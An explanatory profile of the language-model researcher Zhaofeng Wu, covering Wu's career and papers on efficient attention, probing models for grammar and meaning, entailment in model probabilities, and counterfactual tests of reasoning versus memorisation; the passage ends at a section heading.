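# Zhaofeng Wu: career and research on language models

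## Who is Zhaofeng Wu, and how did the path lead to MIT?

Zhaofeng Wu is a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Yoon Kim and researches natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Wu is best known for studying whether language models learn meaning from text or only the patterns of words, and whether a skill they learn in one setting carries over to another. Wu's earliest papers were closer to engineering, and several were about making models more efficient to run.

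A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next or missing piece of text. Developers first pretrain it on very large amounts of general text, then often finetune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. The network processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position in the text. People can't tell what these numbers mean just by looking at them, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to recover some property from the hidden states, such as whether a word is the subject of its verb. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the hidden states probably encode that property. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score, which developers use to judge outputs or to train another model towards the answers people prefer.

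### The University of Washington

Wu comes from Beijing and professes, on a personal homepage, a love of "computers, languages, and teaching computers to understand languages". The degrees fit. Wu took a BS in computer science and a BA in linguistics at the University of Washington in 2019, and an MS in computer science there in 2021, according to the years that Wu gives on the social network Bluesky. (The homepage also has an awards section, which is a joke. One entry is TIME magazine's Person of the Year for 2006, an honour that went to "You", meaning everybody on the internet.)

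Two University of Washington professors supervised Wu's research: Fei Xia in linguistics and Noah Smith in computer science. Smith also worked at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle where Wu would later work, so the affiliations on some of these papers are easy to misread. Wu's homepage lists the research with Smith as done at the university.

Wu entered a 2019 competition in medical language processing with Xia and three others. *WTMED at MEDIQA 2019* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes their system for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, one premise in their data reports that a patient's creatinine ("Cr") was 1.7, up from a baseline of 0.5. This entails "Patient has elevated Cr" and contradicts "Patient has normal Cr", but does neither for "Patient has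 elevated BUN", which concerns a different blood test.

The core of the system was a pretrained text encoder. The team added one component that read each sentence's grammatical structure and another that counted medical terms and overlapping words, but accuracy stayed between 81.2% and 81.7% with or without them. Extra pretraining on about 83 million words of hospital discharge summaries raised it to 83.3%. The dataset had exactly three hypotheses for every premise, one for each label, such as "entailed". The team therefore made the system give each hypothesis in a group a different label, choosing the assignment, out of six possible ones, whose probabilities had the highest sum.

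The entry had the best result on the inference task in a challenge with 72 teams. *Overview of the MEDIQA 2019 Shared Task on Textual Inference, Question Entailment* (2019) gives the top accuracy as 98%. That figure overstates how useful the system would be to a doctor, because the trick needs a matching set of three claims and a doctor may have only one to check. The final entry also used a larger encoder, more training data and the averaged predictions of several models, so it is hard to know how much of the increase from 83% came from any one change.

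By May 2020 Wu had also done an internship at Google, on speech recognition. Phones, cars and home speakers differ widely in computing power, and engineers often fit a network onto a weak device by pruning it, which means setting most of its connections to zero. They ordinarily have to train a separate network for each level of pruning. In *Dynamic Sparsity Neural Networks for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained a single network that can switch between three sizes, with 122.2 million, 39.6 million and 14.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In every round of training, they ran all three sizes and taught the smaller versions to imitate the full one's output before updating the shared parameters.

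On recordings from Google's voice search, the switchable network had a word error rate of 6.0% at full size, compared with 5.9% for a network trained only for that size. At the smallest size, the rates were 9.9% and 9.5%. A cruder scheme, which shrinks each layer by always cutting off its last rows and columns, had an error rate of 34.3% at the smallest size. Wu and colleagues call their network "on par" with separately trained ones. That is fair for the full size but a little generous for the smallest, where the error rate on speech recorded far from the microphone was 7.6%, compared with 7.0% for the separately trained network.

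A third early project, done with Matt Gardner of AI2 while Wu was still at the university, is closer to the later research because it analyzed a working system to find the sources of its competence and its mistakes. *Understanding Mention Detector-Linker Interaction in Neural Coreference Resolution* (Wu and Gardner, 2020) examined a leading program for working out which phrases in a document refer to the same thing. The program has a detector, which picks out candidate phrases, and a linker, which connects each candidate to an earlier phrase or to none. Designers had traditionally tuned the detector to miss as few phrases as possible, since the linker cannot recover a phrase that never reaches it. On the standard test data, the detector caught 96% of the phrases it needed, but only 28% of its candidates were such phrases.

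Wu and Gardner tested how much this noise matters by replacing parts of the program with "oracles" that always give the right answer. When they removed every false candidate and retrained the linker, the overall score rose from 78.3 to 90.0 out of 100. When they instead supplied every missing phrase, it rose only to 79.7. But the noise matters mainly because there is so much of it. Restoring one missed phrase helped five to eight times as much as deleting one false candidate. A cleaner detector is also hard to build, because a detector that judges each phrase separately has trouble telling whether another phrase refers to the same thing. For example, "the dog" refers to nothing else in "The dog barks", but it shares a referent with "itself" in "The dog barks at itself". The noise would not matter with a perfect linker, which scored 97.1 even with the original noisy candidates.

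### Making attention cheaper

Smith's group was also trying to make the transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all modern language models, more efficient. Wu worked on this with Hao Peng, then Smith's doctoral student and later a postdoctoral researcher at AI2.

The expensive part is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each word to the others. For every token (a word or a piece of one) the network computes three lists of numbers: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the token's query with the key of every token in the text, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

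$$\text{attn}(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(q \cdot k_j)}\, v_i$$

With $N$ tokens, each of the $N$ queries takes $N$ comparisons, for a total of $N^2$. A text of a thousand tokens needs a million comparisons, and a text twice as long needs four million. When a model writes text, it compares each token only with earlier ones, which roughly halves the count, but the count still grows with the square of the length.

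Peng, Kasai and colleagues (2021), in *ABC*, studied what happens if the network has only a fixed number of memory slots, $n$, however long the text gets. Each token receives a control vector $\phi_i$, a list of $n$ numbers that sets how much of its key and value goes into each slot. For the keys, the memory is

$$\tilde{K} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i \otimes k_i$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. The values get a memory of the same form. Each query now needs $n$ comparisons instead of $N$, for a total of $nN$. With 64 slots, a thousand tokens take 64,000 comparisons and two thousand take 128,000, so doubling the text merely doubles the work. The price is that tokens have to share slots, and some information gets lost in the mixing.

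Peng and colleagues showed that several existing methods differ only in how they choose $\phi$. One method keeps the most recent $n$ tokens. Another, Linformer, uses a token's position in the text to decide where it goes. Other researchers had thought Linformer couldn't be used to write text one token at a time. Peng and colleagues used their new equations to prove that it could, though it did badly at predicting Wikipedia text. Their own method computes $\phi$ from the token's content, using a small learned network.

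They measured the loss on Wikipedia text with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Standard attention scored 19.0, their version with 64 slots scored 19.5, and Linformer scored 30.7. In English-to-German translation, their version needed only 32 slots to match standard attention. With 64 slots, the network read passages of 512 tokens 1.5 times as fast and used half the memory. Wu worked on the paper while at Washington and is fifth of its eight authors, so it is better evidence of the group's interests than of Wu's own ideas.

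Wu did lead the next paper, on translating several sentences together so that pronouns and word choices stay consistent. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Context With Linear Attention for Scalable Document-Level Translation*, used an earlier invention of Peng's that avoids the $N^2$ problem by a piece of algebra. Take a function $\psi$, built from random numbers, such that $\exp(q \cdot k) \approx \psi(q) \cdot \psi(k)$. The top half of the attention formula then becomes

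$$\sum_{i} \exp(q \cdot k_i)\, v_i^\top \approx \psi(q) \cdot \sum_{i} \psi(k_i)\, v_i^\top$$

and the sum on the right no longer contains the query. The network can keep that sum as a running total, add one term for each new token and reuse it for every query. The bottom half of the formula works in the same way. Each new token therefore costs the same, whether it is the tenth or the ten-thousandth.

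A running total keeps everything, however, so a long document eventually overfills it. Wu and colleagues therefore added a gate that multiplies the total by a number between 0 and 1 at the start of each sentence, so that earlier sentences gradually count for less. On Chinese-to-English TED talks, in windows of four sentences, the gated version scored 31.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 30.7 without the gate and 30.4 for standard attention. The gate made no difference on film and television subtitles, perhaps because their sentences are only about half as long.

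The gains in speed grew with the length of the text. At fifteen sentences, the new method ran 2.1 times as fast as standard attention on a graphics processor and 19.2 times as fast on an ordinary processor. That test measured only speed, because hardly any data existed for judging translations with so much context. Standard attention translating one sentence at a time had the best score on the TED talks, 31.7. The new method made long context practical, but by this measure long context was not shown to improve translation. Context did help on separate tests of consistency.

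### AI2 and the move to MIT

After the master's degree, Wu became a predoctoral young investigator at AI2. The post lasts one to three years, and AI2's *Allen AI Predoctoral Young Investigators* describes it as preparation for graduate research. Neither of Wu's profiles dates the post, but papers show that Wu had an AI2 affiliation by October 2021 and an MIT email address by October 2022.

One of Wu's papers from the AI2 period is about prompting, which means getting a pretrained model to do a task without retraining all of it. The prompt can be an instruction in ordinary words or a short series of learned numbers placed in front of the text. Developers adjust these numbers on a handful of examples while the rest of the model stays fixed. Both kinds of prompt take less computation than full finetuning but are usually less accurate. In *Continued Pretraining for Better Zero- and Few-Shot Promptability*,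 Wu, Logan and colleagues (2022) tried to narrow this gap with an additional round of pretraining on many tasks. They attached a learned prompt during that round and trained it together with the whole model, so that the model would already be adapted to having one.

They tested the result on kinds of task left out of the training, with 16 examples each. For a model of 770 million parameters, the recipe scored 30.2 against 23.1 for the strongest earlier method, on a scale where zero is random guessing. The advantage shrank with size. At 3 billion parameters, using a stronger type of prompt that feeds into every layer, the scores were 43.2 and 42.9, a difference that could be chance. Today's leading models are far larger than either, so the recipe may matter less now than it did in 2022. Meta-learning, a more elaborate approach that trains a model specifically to adapt quickly, did worse than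 the simple recipe throughout. But Wu and colleagues lacked the resources to tune its settings, and meta-learning is notoriously sensitive to them.

Wu applied to doctoral programmes in 2021, according to a table that PLDB, a database of programming languages, copied from cs-sop.org. That date and the MIT address on the October 2022 papers suggest that Wu started at MIT in 2022, most likely in the autumn. Wu, Ross and Shen created cs-sop.org in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to help people applying for PhDs in computer science. Past applicants share their statements of purpose there, and some add advice. A guide on Stanford's computer science site, *general advice for cs phd applicants*, links to it.

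Kim, an associate professor in MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, works on training large models efficiently and on understanding the limits of AI systems. Wu had already done some work on both, but at MIT focused mainly on the limits, continuing a study of grammar and meaning in language models that had begun with Peng and Smith. In the autumn of 2023, Wu gave a talk titled "Language Models: A Reality Check" at Princeton, Cornell and elsewhere. Wu's papers with Kim from these years test whether models can handle familiar tasks under changed rules and whether they represent different languages in a shared internal space.

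Wu also did industry research during the doctorate, mostly on reward models. Both of Wu's Google papers came from internships. The speech recognition paper came from the internship during the Washington years, and *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024), on using a reward model from one language to train a model in another, came from a part-time internship while Wu was at MIT. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) shows that rewording an input can reverse a reward model's judgment. It describes the research only as "work done at Meta", but the work probably came from an internship, since Wu's homepage, whose list of papers stops in 2024, already mentions one there. *Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), on transferring skills from one programming language to another, states that the work was done during Wu's internship at Meta.

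That last paper dates from April 2026 and lists both Meta and MIT as affiliations. Kim's website lists Wu as a member of the MIT group, and Wu's own profiles still describe Wu as a PhD student.

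## Do language models learn grammar and meaning from text alone?

Between 2020 and 2026, Wu worked on four papers about what a model can learn of a language from text alone. The background to all four is *Climbing towards NLU*, in which the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, even from vast amounts of text. One of the two was at the University of Washington, where Wu was then a student.

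The argument depends on how form and meaning are defined. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. For example, "Open the window!" is about a real window. A model trained on text gets only the forms, so its data lacks the other side of the relation it would have to learn.

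Bender and Koller illustrated this with a hyper-intelligent octopus. Two people, stranded on separate islands, chat through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the line and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other person describes a coconut catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", which works only because she reads a meaning into it. But when she asks how to fight off a bear with a couple of sticks, the octopus has no idea what she is talking about. GPT-2, a well-known model of the time, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

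Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. This is evidence against the octopus story but doesn't cleanly refute it, because developers also train chatbots on human ratings and often on images. The harder disagreement is over the word "meaning". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates linguistic meaning, which an expression keeps across contexts, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends by it on a particular occasion. No test on text alone could show that a model has grasped an intention. But Bender and Koller held that models can't learn linguistic meaning from form either, and that claim is easier to test, because researchers can check whether a model captures relations between sentences, such as equivalence or entailment. The chapter on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Christopher Potts and colleagues,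 found no definitive reason to think that future models could never understand language. Wu's papers look for evidence of the narrower ability to capture relations between sentences.

### Who did what to whom

In *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies* (2020), Wu, Peng and Smith studied predicate-argument structure, roughly who does what to whom. In a shortened version of their example, "This technique is impossible to apply to crops", the predicate "apply" has two arguments: "technique", the thing people apply, and "crops", the thing they apply it to. A grammatical analysis connects "technique" to "apply" only through other words. A semantic analysis connects "apply" directly to both arguments and leaves out words with no meaning of their own, like the "to" before "apply".

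The team trained probes to recover both kinds of links from the hidden states of RoBERTa, a model from 2019. Because one task might be harder than the other, they also trained a stronger parser for each task, which could adjust RoBERTa itself, and measured how far the probe fell short of it. The stronger parsers scored about the same, 95.2 out of 100 for grammar and 94.2 for meaning. The probes scored 81.7 for grammar and 70.7 for meaning, and got the whole sentence right 13.9% and 3.1% of the time. A version of RoBERTa nearly three times as large did worse on both tasks.

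This shows that grammar was easier to extract from the hidden states than meaning, but the meaning may still have been present. The probe was a linear classifier, which can only find information that is arranged fairly simply, and the stronger parser did very well by building on the same model.

Wu and colleagues then gave RoBERTa the semantic links directly. A separate parser identified the links in each sentence, and an extra network passed information along them during finetuning. The average score on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, rose from 86.4 to 87.0. Grammatical links raised it only to 86.7. The gain from semantic links was small, and the full system took 1.4 to 1.8 times as long to run. The semantic links helped more when training data was scarce. With 392 examples of an entailment task, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 61.2%, whereas with all 392,000 it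 rose from 87.7% to 87.9%. The links also helped a little with misleading sentence pairs such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker", which does not entail "The banker stopped the actor".

### When meaning depends on context

RoBERTa's training text was uncontrolled, so a failure could come from the model, the text or the language itself. Wu's next paper on the subject used an invented language to separate these causes. The paper built on a theoretical result from Smith's group about assertions, which are places in a text that give indirect evidence of what expressions mean. For example, programmers write tests that state what a piece of code should output, and Bender and Koller had accepted that such tests might provide a weak link to meaning. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues proved that a learner with access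 to assertions can in principle work out which expressions are equivalent if the language is "strongly transparent", meaning that every expression has the same meaning wherever it occurs. Otherwise, the task can be impossible for any computer.

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested whether real models learn what the theory allows. The language they used contained only true (T), false (F), "and", "or" and "not". They pretrained small models on hundreds of millions of statements such as $(T \wedge F) = (F \vee F)$, which is correct because both sides are false. The models never saw T or F alone on one side, so no statement directly gave the value of an expression.

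A model built like GPT-2, which predicts the next token, learned the language almost perfectly. A probe on its hidden states classified whether two new expressions were equivalent with 98.8% accuracy, and a more flexible probe reached 100%. The same probes scored 50% on an untrained model, which is chance, so they weren't solving the problem by themselves.

The team then changed one rule. In the new language, "not T" also turns certain other Ts into F, including any T in the expression that it is joined to. Consider

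$$((\neg T) \vee T)$$

In the original language this is "false or true", which is true. In the altered language the "not T" on the left makes the T on the right false, so the whole expression is false. The grammar is the same, but T no longer has a fixed meaning. The simpler probe's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 79.9%. The researchers also had a second model, built like RoBERTa to fill in missing tokens, evaluate expressions directly, and its accuracy fell from 95.4% to chance.

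Even the original positive result depended on training data that included each statement in reverse ($b = a$ as well as $a = b$) and each expression set equal to itself. Without these additions, the probe performed at chance. The experiment shows that form can teach this kind of meaning, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary text does, because people don't write English this way.

For English, Wu and colleagues studied what philosophers call referential opacity, where swapping two names for the same person can change whether a sentence is true. Superman and Clark Kent are the same person, so if Superman lifted a car, Clark Kent lifted a car. But if Lois Lane doesn't know they are the same person, "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false.

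It follows that English is not strongly transparent. Suppose that it were, and that some function $f$ computes the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. The two names have the same meaning, since they pick out the same person, so

$$f(\text{Lois Lane believes}, \text{Superman}, \text{is a hero}) = f(\text{Lois Lane believes}, \text{Clark Kent}, \text{is a hero})$$

But the two sentences can differ in truth, so their meanings cannot be equal. At least one part must change its meaning with the context. (This counts a name's ordinary meaning as simply the person it refers to, which some philosophers dispute.)

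The test used pairs such as "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space". A woman might want to meet Gagarin without knowing or caring that he went to space, so swapping the phrases in "she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" can change whether the sentence is true. Replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" in "He speaks Lao" cannot. Probes on the largest GPT-2 and BERT models told the two cases apart perfectly, but they could do this by spotting verbs like "wants". The team then joined one clause of each kind, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the name in only one of them. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT, no better than guessing.

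The logic experiment gives a reason to be cautious about this result. There, the simple probe was also at chance on the RoBERTa-style model, even though that model could evaluate 95.4% of expressions correctly, so a probe can fail on a model that has learned the material. Wu and colleagues also compared how close the sentences' hidden states were, without using a probe, and again found no sign of the distinction. The result is best read as a finding about two models from 2018 and 2019. After enough finetuning on examples, both models passed the test almost perfectly, though they may have used a shortcut.

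Wu worked with a team that included Koller on ambiguity, a more everyday way for meaning to depend on context. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presented AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 examples in which an ambiguity affects what a sentence entails. "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news, and only the second reading rules out that the cat is fine. When GPT-4 had to spell out the possible readings, human judges accepted 32% of its answers, compared with 90% of those in the dataset. GPT-4 was among the strongest models in 2023, so the weakness was not limited to small models, but several generations of models have followed it.

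### Entailment in the probabilities

Probes need labelled examples. A more direct way to look for meaning is to use the probabilities that a model gives to text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) worked out how to do this in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They started from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers try to be informative without saying too much. Someone who has said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which is a contradiction, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing, but might add "One is orange", which is new information. How likely one sentence is to follow another therefore partly reflects what the sentences mean.

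In their model, a speaker chooses the next sentence with a probability that rises with its information and falls with its cost, for example its length. Suppose that sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$. Then $y$ gives no information after $x$, and only its cost matters. The same is true of repeating $y$ after itself. So the choice between saying $y$ and stopping should be equally lopsided in both cases:

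$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

Here $p(xy)$ is the probability of $x$ followed by $y$, and "end" marks the end of the text. Taking logarithms and moving everything to one side gives the entailment test:

$$\hat{E}(x,y) = \log p(xy) - \log p(x\,\text{end}) - \log p(yy) + \log p(y\,\text{end})$$

A score near zero means that $x$ entails $y$, and a higher score means that $y$ says something new. (A later correction noted that near-contradictions can also score close to zero.)

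Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to twelve models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. On four large collections of sentence pairs, the score separated entailment from non-entailment better than chance, and it generally worked better in models that predicted text better. But pairs with entailment had higher scores, when they should have had lower ones. To check that this wasn't an accident of the formula, the team trained a simple classifier to learn weights for the four probabilities. The learned weights mostly had the opposite signs to those in the formula too.

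The most likely problem was the theory's assumption that people avoid redundancy. The team took runs of six sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources and looked for cases where the first five already entailed the sixth. Using two automatic classifiers and a manual check, they found rates from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in one collection of news, far above the roughly 0.001% the theory predicted. About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions, such as a reviewer complaining about a lemon in the beer and adding "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as "Fairly disappointed in the oysters" after several sentences on what was wrong with them.

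Merrill and colleagues considered whether people repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If so, repeating the first sentence several times inside the test should cancel the effect and restore the predicted direction. It didn't. They had more luck with explanations. If $x$ explains $y$, then hearing $x$ makes $y$ easier to process. Write $\Delta(x,y)$ for the effort that $x$ saves and $E(x,y)$ for the score under the old theory. The test then measures

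$$\hat{E}(x,y) = E(x,y) + \Delta(x,y) - \Delta(y,y)$$

When $x$ entails $y$, it often also explains $y$, so $\Delta(x,y)$ can be large enough to raise the score. They called this account preliminary, and it does not cover sentences with "and" or "or", for which the test worked in the original direction. For example, "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", but people rarely say one after the other. Models might also misestimate some probabilities, especially those of repeated sentences, because they tend to copy.

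Models trained mostly on text, without entailment labels, give probabilities that partly track entailment. This is evidence against the strong form of Bender and Koller's claim. But the probabilities make a poor practical test for entailment, because the user must already know, for each kind of sentence, whether a high or low score indicates entailment.

### Grammar apart from probability

Bender and Koller accepted that models learn some grammar, which is part of form. Other critics doubt even that. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that language models lack the distinction between a grammatical sentence and a likely one. People make that distinction easily. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but the mistake is common and the sentence is fairly likely. A long sentence about the same key being too rusty to go into its lock can be grammatical but much less likely.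 A model outputs a set of probabilities, so it is natural to suspect that it doesn't represent correctness separately from likelihood.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for a representation of grammaticality in the models' hidden states. Wu was the third of five authors, who also included Kim. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged each one where possible by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies. Natural mistakes seldom look like this, so a probe that had only learned to spot random damage should do poorly on tests of grammar.

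On BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail ("The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself"), the probe on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model picked the correct sentence 88% of the time. Choosing the sentence with the higher probability, averaged over its length, was right 75% of the time. The probe was more accurate than this method on all six models, though by only about one percentage point on one of them. It was less accurate on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can fill in.

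The difference is clearer without matched pairs. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one; guessing would give 0.5. All results use the same Gemma model, and the probe was trained only on English. Each language has its own test, so scores aren't comparable across rows.

| Language of the test | Probe | String probability |
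|---|---|---|
| English (BLiMP) | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Swedish | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Dutch | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Italian | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Russian | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The transfer to other languages is striking for a probe that was not trained on them, although 0.65 is far from reliable. Transfer was weaker in smaller models, and in Dutch, comparing probabilities was still a better way to choose between matched pairs. Probes trained on the other languages transferred poorly in the one small model where the team tried this, perhaps because English dominates the training text.

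A probe could score well on grammar by detecting anything odd about a sentence, so Wang and colleagues tried theirs on pairs of grammatical sentences in which one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". String probability did better than the probe on these pairs, as expected if the probe mostly tracks grammar. The probe's scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with string probability.

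Two months later, Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, reported a similar finding from outside Wu's circle. (This is Najoung Kim of Boston University, not Wu's adviser.) They used 25 models and an even simpler probe. It averages the hidden states of the grammatical sentences, subtracts the average for the ungrammatical ones, and uses the resulting direction $\theta$ to classify a new sentence with hidden state $h$:

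$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}, \qquad \text{grammatical if } \theta \cdot h > 0$$

They trained the probe on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook and tested it on the 67 parts of BLiMP. It detected grammaticality in 13% of the parts for the smallest model and 94% for the largest. Detection was a modest standard: the probe had to score at least five points higher than one trained on shuffled labels. On matched pairs, the simple probe scored up to 13 points lower than probability in small models and up to 7 points higher in some large ones. These results are less favorable to probes than those of Wang and colleagues, who also chose the best layer of each model.

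Li and Kim's controls were stricter. They trained some probes on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn to treat unlikely sentences as grammatical. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Plausibility mattered somewhat more. Grammar probes worked on tests of plausibility, truth and similar properties in about 11% of cases, compared with 56% for other grammar tests. When Li and Kim removed the directions associated with those other properties, the grammar probes worked nearly as well as before. The probes transferred well from English to other languages in the Llama models, but transfer dropped sharply in two of the other three models.

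Together the papers make Katzir's position hard to defend, at least for models with a billion parameters or more. They don't show that a model uses this information when it generates text, since a probe can find information that the rest of the network doesn't use. They also don't show how the distinction arises. Li and Kim point out that the training text may include language lessons and linguistics papers, even the paper that introduced BLiMP, so some of what models learn about grammar may come from people explaining it. They suggest repeating the work on models whose training text has been carefully screened for such material.

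## Do language models reason, or recite what they have seen?

A model's training text also complicates tests of reasoning. A model that solves a problem may have worked out the answer, or the same problem may have been in its training text. Researchers can write new problems to avoid this, but a new sum is still usually in base 10, and models are trained on far more sums in base 10 than in any other base.

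Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, therefore changed the rules of familiar tasks. Wu wrote the paper with eight others, including Kim and Jacob Andreas, another MIT professor. They describe a task as a function $f_w$, where $f$ is the skill, such as addition, and $w$ is the set of conditions under which someone uses it, such as the number base. For the sum 27 + 62,

$$f_{\text{base 10}}(27, 62) = 89, \qquad f_{\text{base 9}}(27, 62) = 100$$

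Base 9 has no digit 9, so nine is written as 10. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, you start with 7 + 2, which makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1 again, which gives 100. This is ordinary school addition, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned to add should manage the sum in either base, while one that has only stored common answers might give 89, the base-10 answer, which isn't a valid number in base 9.

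### Eleven familiar tasks with changed rules

Wu and colleagues call the altered version a counterfactual task. The altered rules had to be less common than the usual ones, but not necessarily new. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2, with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step." The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent with that instruction, except for writing programs, where the team didn't use it. A range means the team tried several versions of the change.

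| Task | Change | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2 | 38.6–74.0 |
| Predicting what a Python program does | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Writing Python programs | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | Different word orders | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises defy common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |
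| Locating objects from compass directions | Directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 |
| Drawing objects with code | Upside down or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 |
| Fingering guitar chords | One or two strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 |
| Recalling notes from famous tunes | Different keys | 64.3 | 44.9 |
| Deciding whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops trade places | 87.8 | 53.6 |
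| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 |

A model could fail because it misread the new rule, so each task came with an easier question to check for this. For addition, the model had to give the next number (in base 9, 20 comes after 18), and GPT-4 got 90% of these right in base 9. For chess, it had to say where the knights and bishops start. GPT-4 was always right, but it still did barely better than chance at judging whether the openings were legal. It is less clear that the weaker models understood the rules. PaLM 2 gave the correct next number in base 9 only 53.5% of the time, so its near-zero score on base-9 sums may reflect trouble with the notation more than with addition.

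### Harder, less practised or memorised?

The changed tasks may also just be harder. Wu and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty equal but concede they couldn't always. For example, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10, and a musician may need to recall a tune in its usual key before moving it to another.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain the addition results, however. Sums are longer in base 8 than in base 9, yet GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9. It also did better in base 16 than in base 11. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. Similarly, swapping north and south usually lowered performance the least of the compass changes, perhaps because the vertical axis points down in some plotting software.

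So familiarity matters, perhaps because the model has memorised answers or perhaps because it has had more practice at a general procedure. Wu and colleagues see a sign of memorisation in GPT-4's results on longer numbers. When the numbers had four digits instead of two, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 but from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. This is weak evidence. A model could memorise all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so practice seems a better explanation for most of the four-digit results.

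The experiment with worked examples also supports the practice explanation. When the team put 16 solved sums in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and reached 99.9% in base 8. Sixteen sums can't supply the answers to a thousand others, so GPT-4 must already have had some general ability to add. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the gap that remained in the other three bases, where each further example helped less.

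Checking a model's intermediate steps gives more direct evidence of memorisation. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, the science journalist Ananya describes a multiplication study by Nouha Dziri of AI2 and colleagues. They found that a model's final answer could be right even when the calculations leading to it were completely wrong, which would not happen if the model were following the procedure.

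The gap could also be too small, because the changed rules appear in some training text too and the logic task has a possible shortcut. Given the premise that headphones are the cutest creatures, a model could change "headphones" back to "dogs" and solve the ordinary version. This may be why GPT-4 still scored 82.7% on the changed logic task.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models "may possess abstract task-solving skills to an extent" but often also rely on narrow procedures that don't transfer. They treat reasoning and reciting as compatible, and note that the models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones too.

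The press release, MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024), makes stronger claims. It describes the arithmetic results as "indicating a lack of generalizable addition ability", which is hard to reconcile with 88% accuracy in base 9 after a few examples. It also states that the models did no better than random guessing, which is roughly true of chess, but they beat chance on most tasks. Wu's comment in the release was milder: models "struggle when the terrain gets unfamiliar". The release also quotes Hao Peng, by then a professor at the University of Illinois, who thought the models' ability to solve unseen tasks "perhaps far more limited than anticipated by many". Peng was informed but not independent, having written several earlier papers with Wu and given feedback on this one.

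### Would people do any better?

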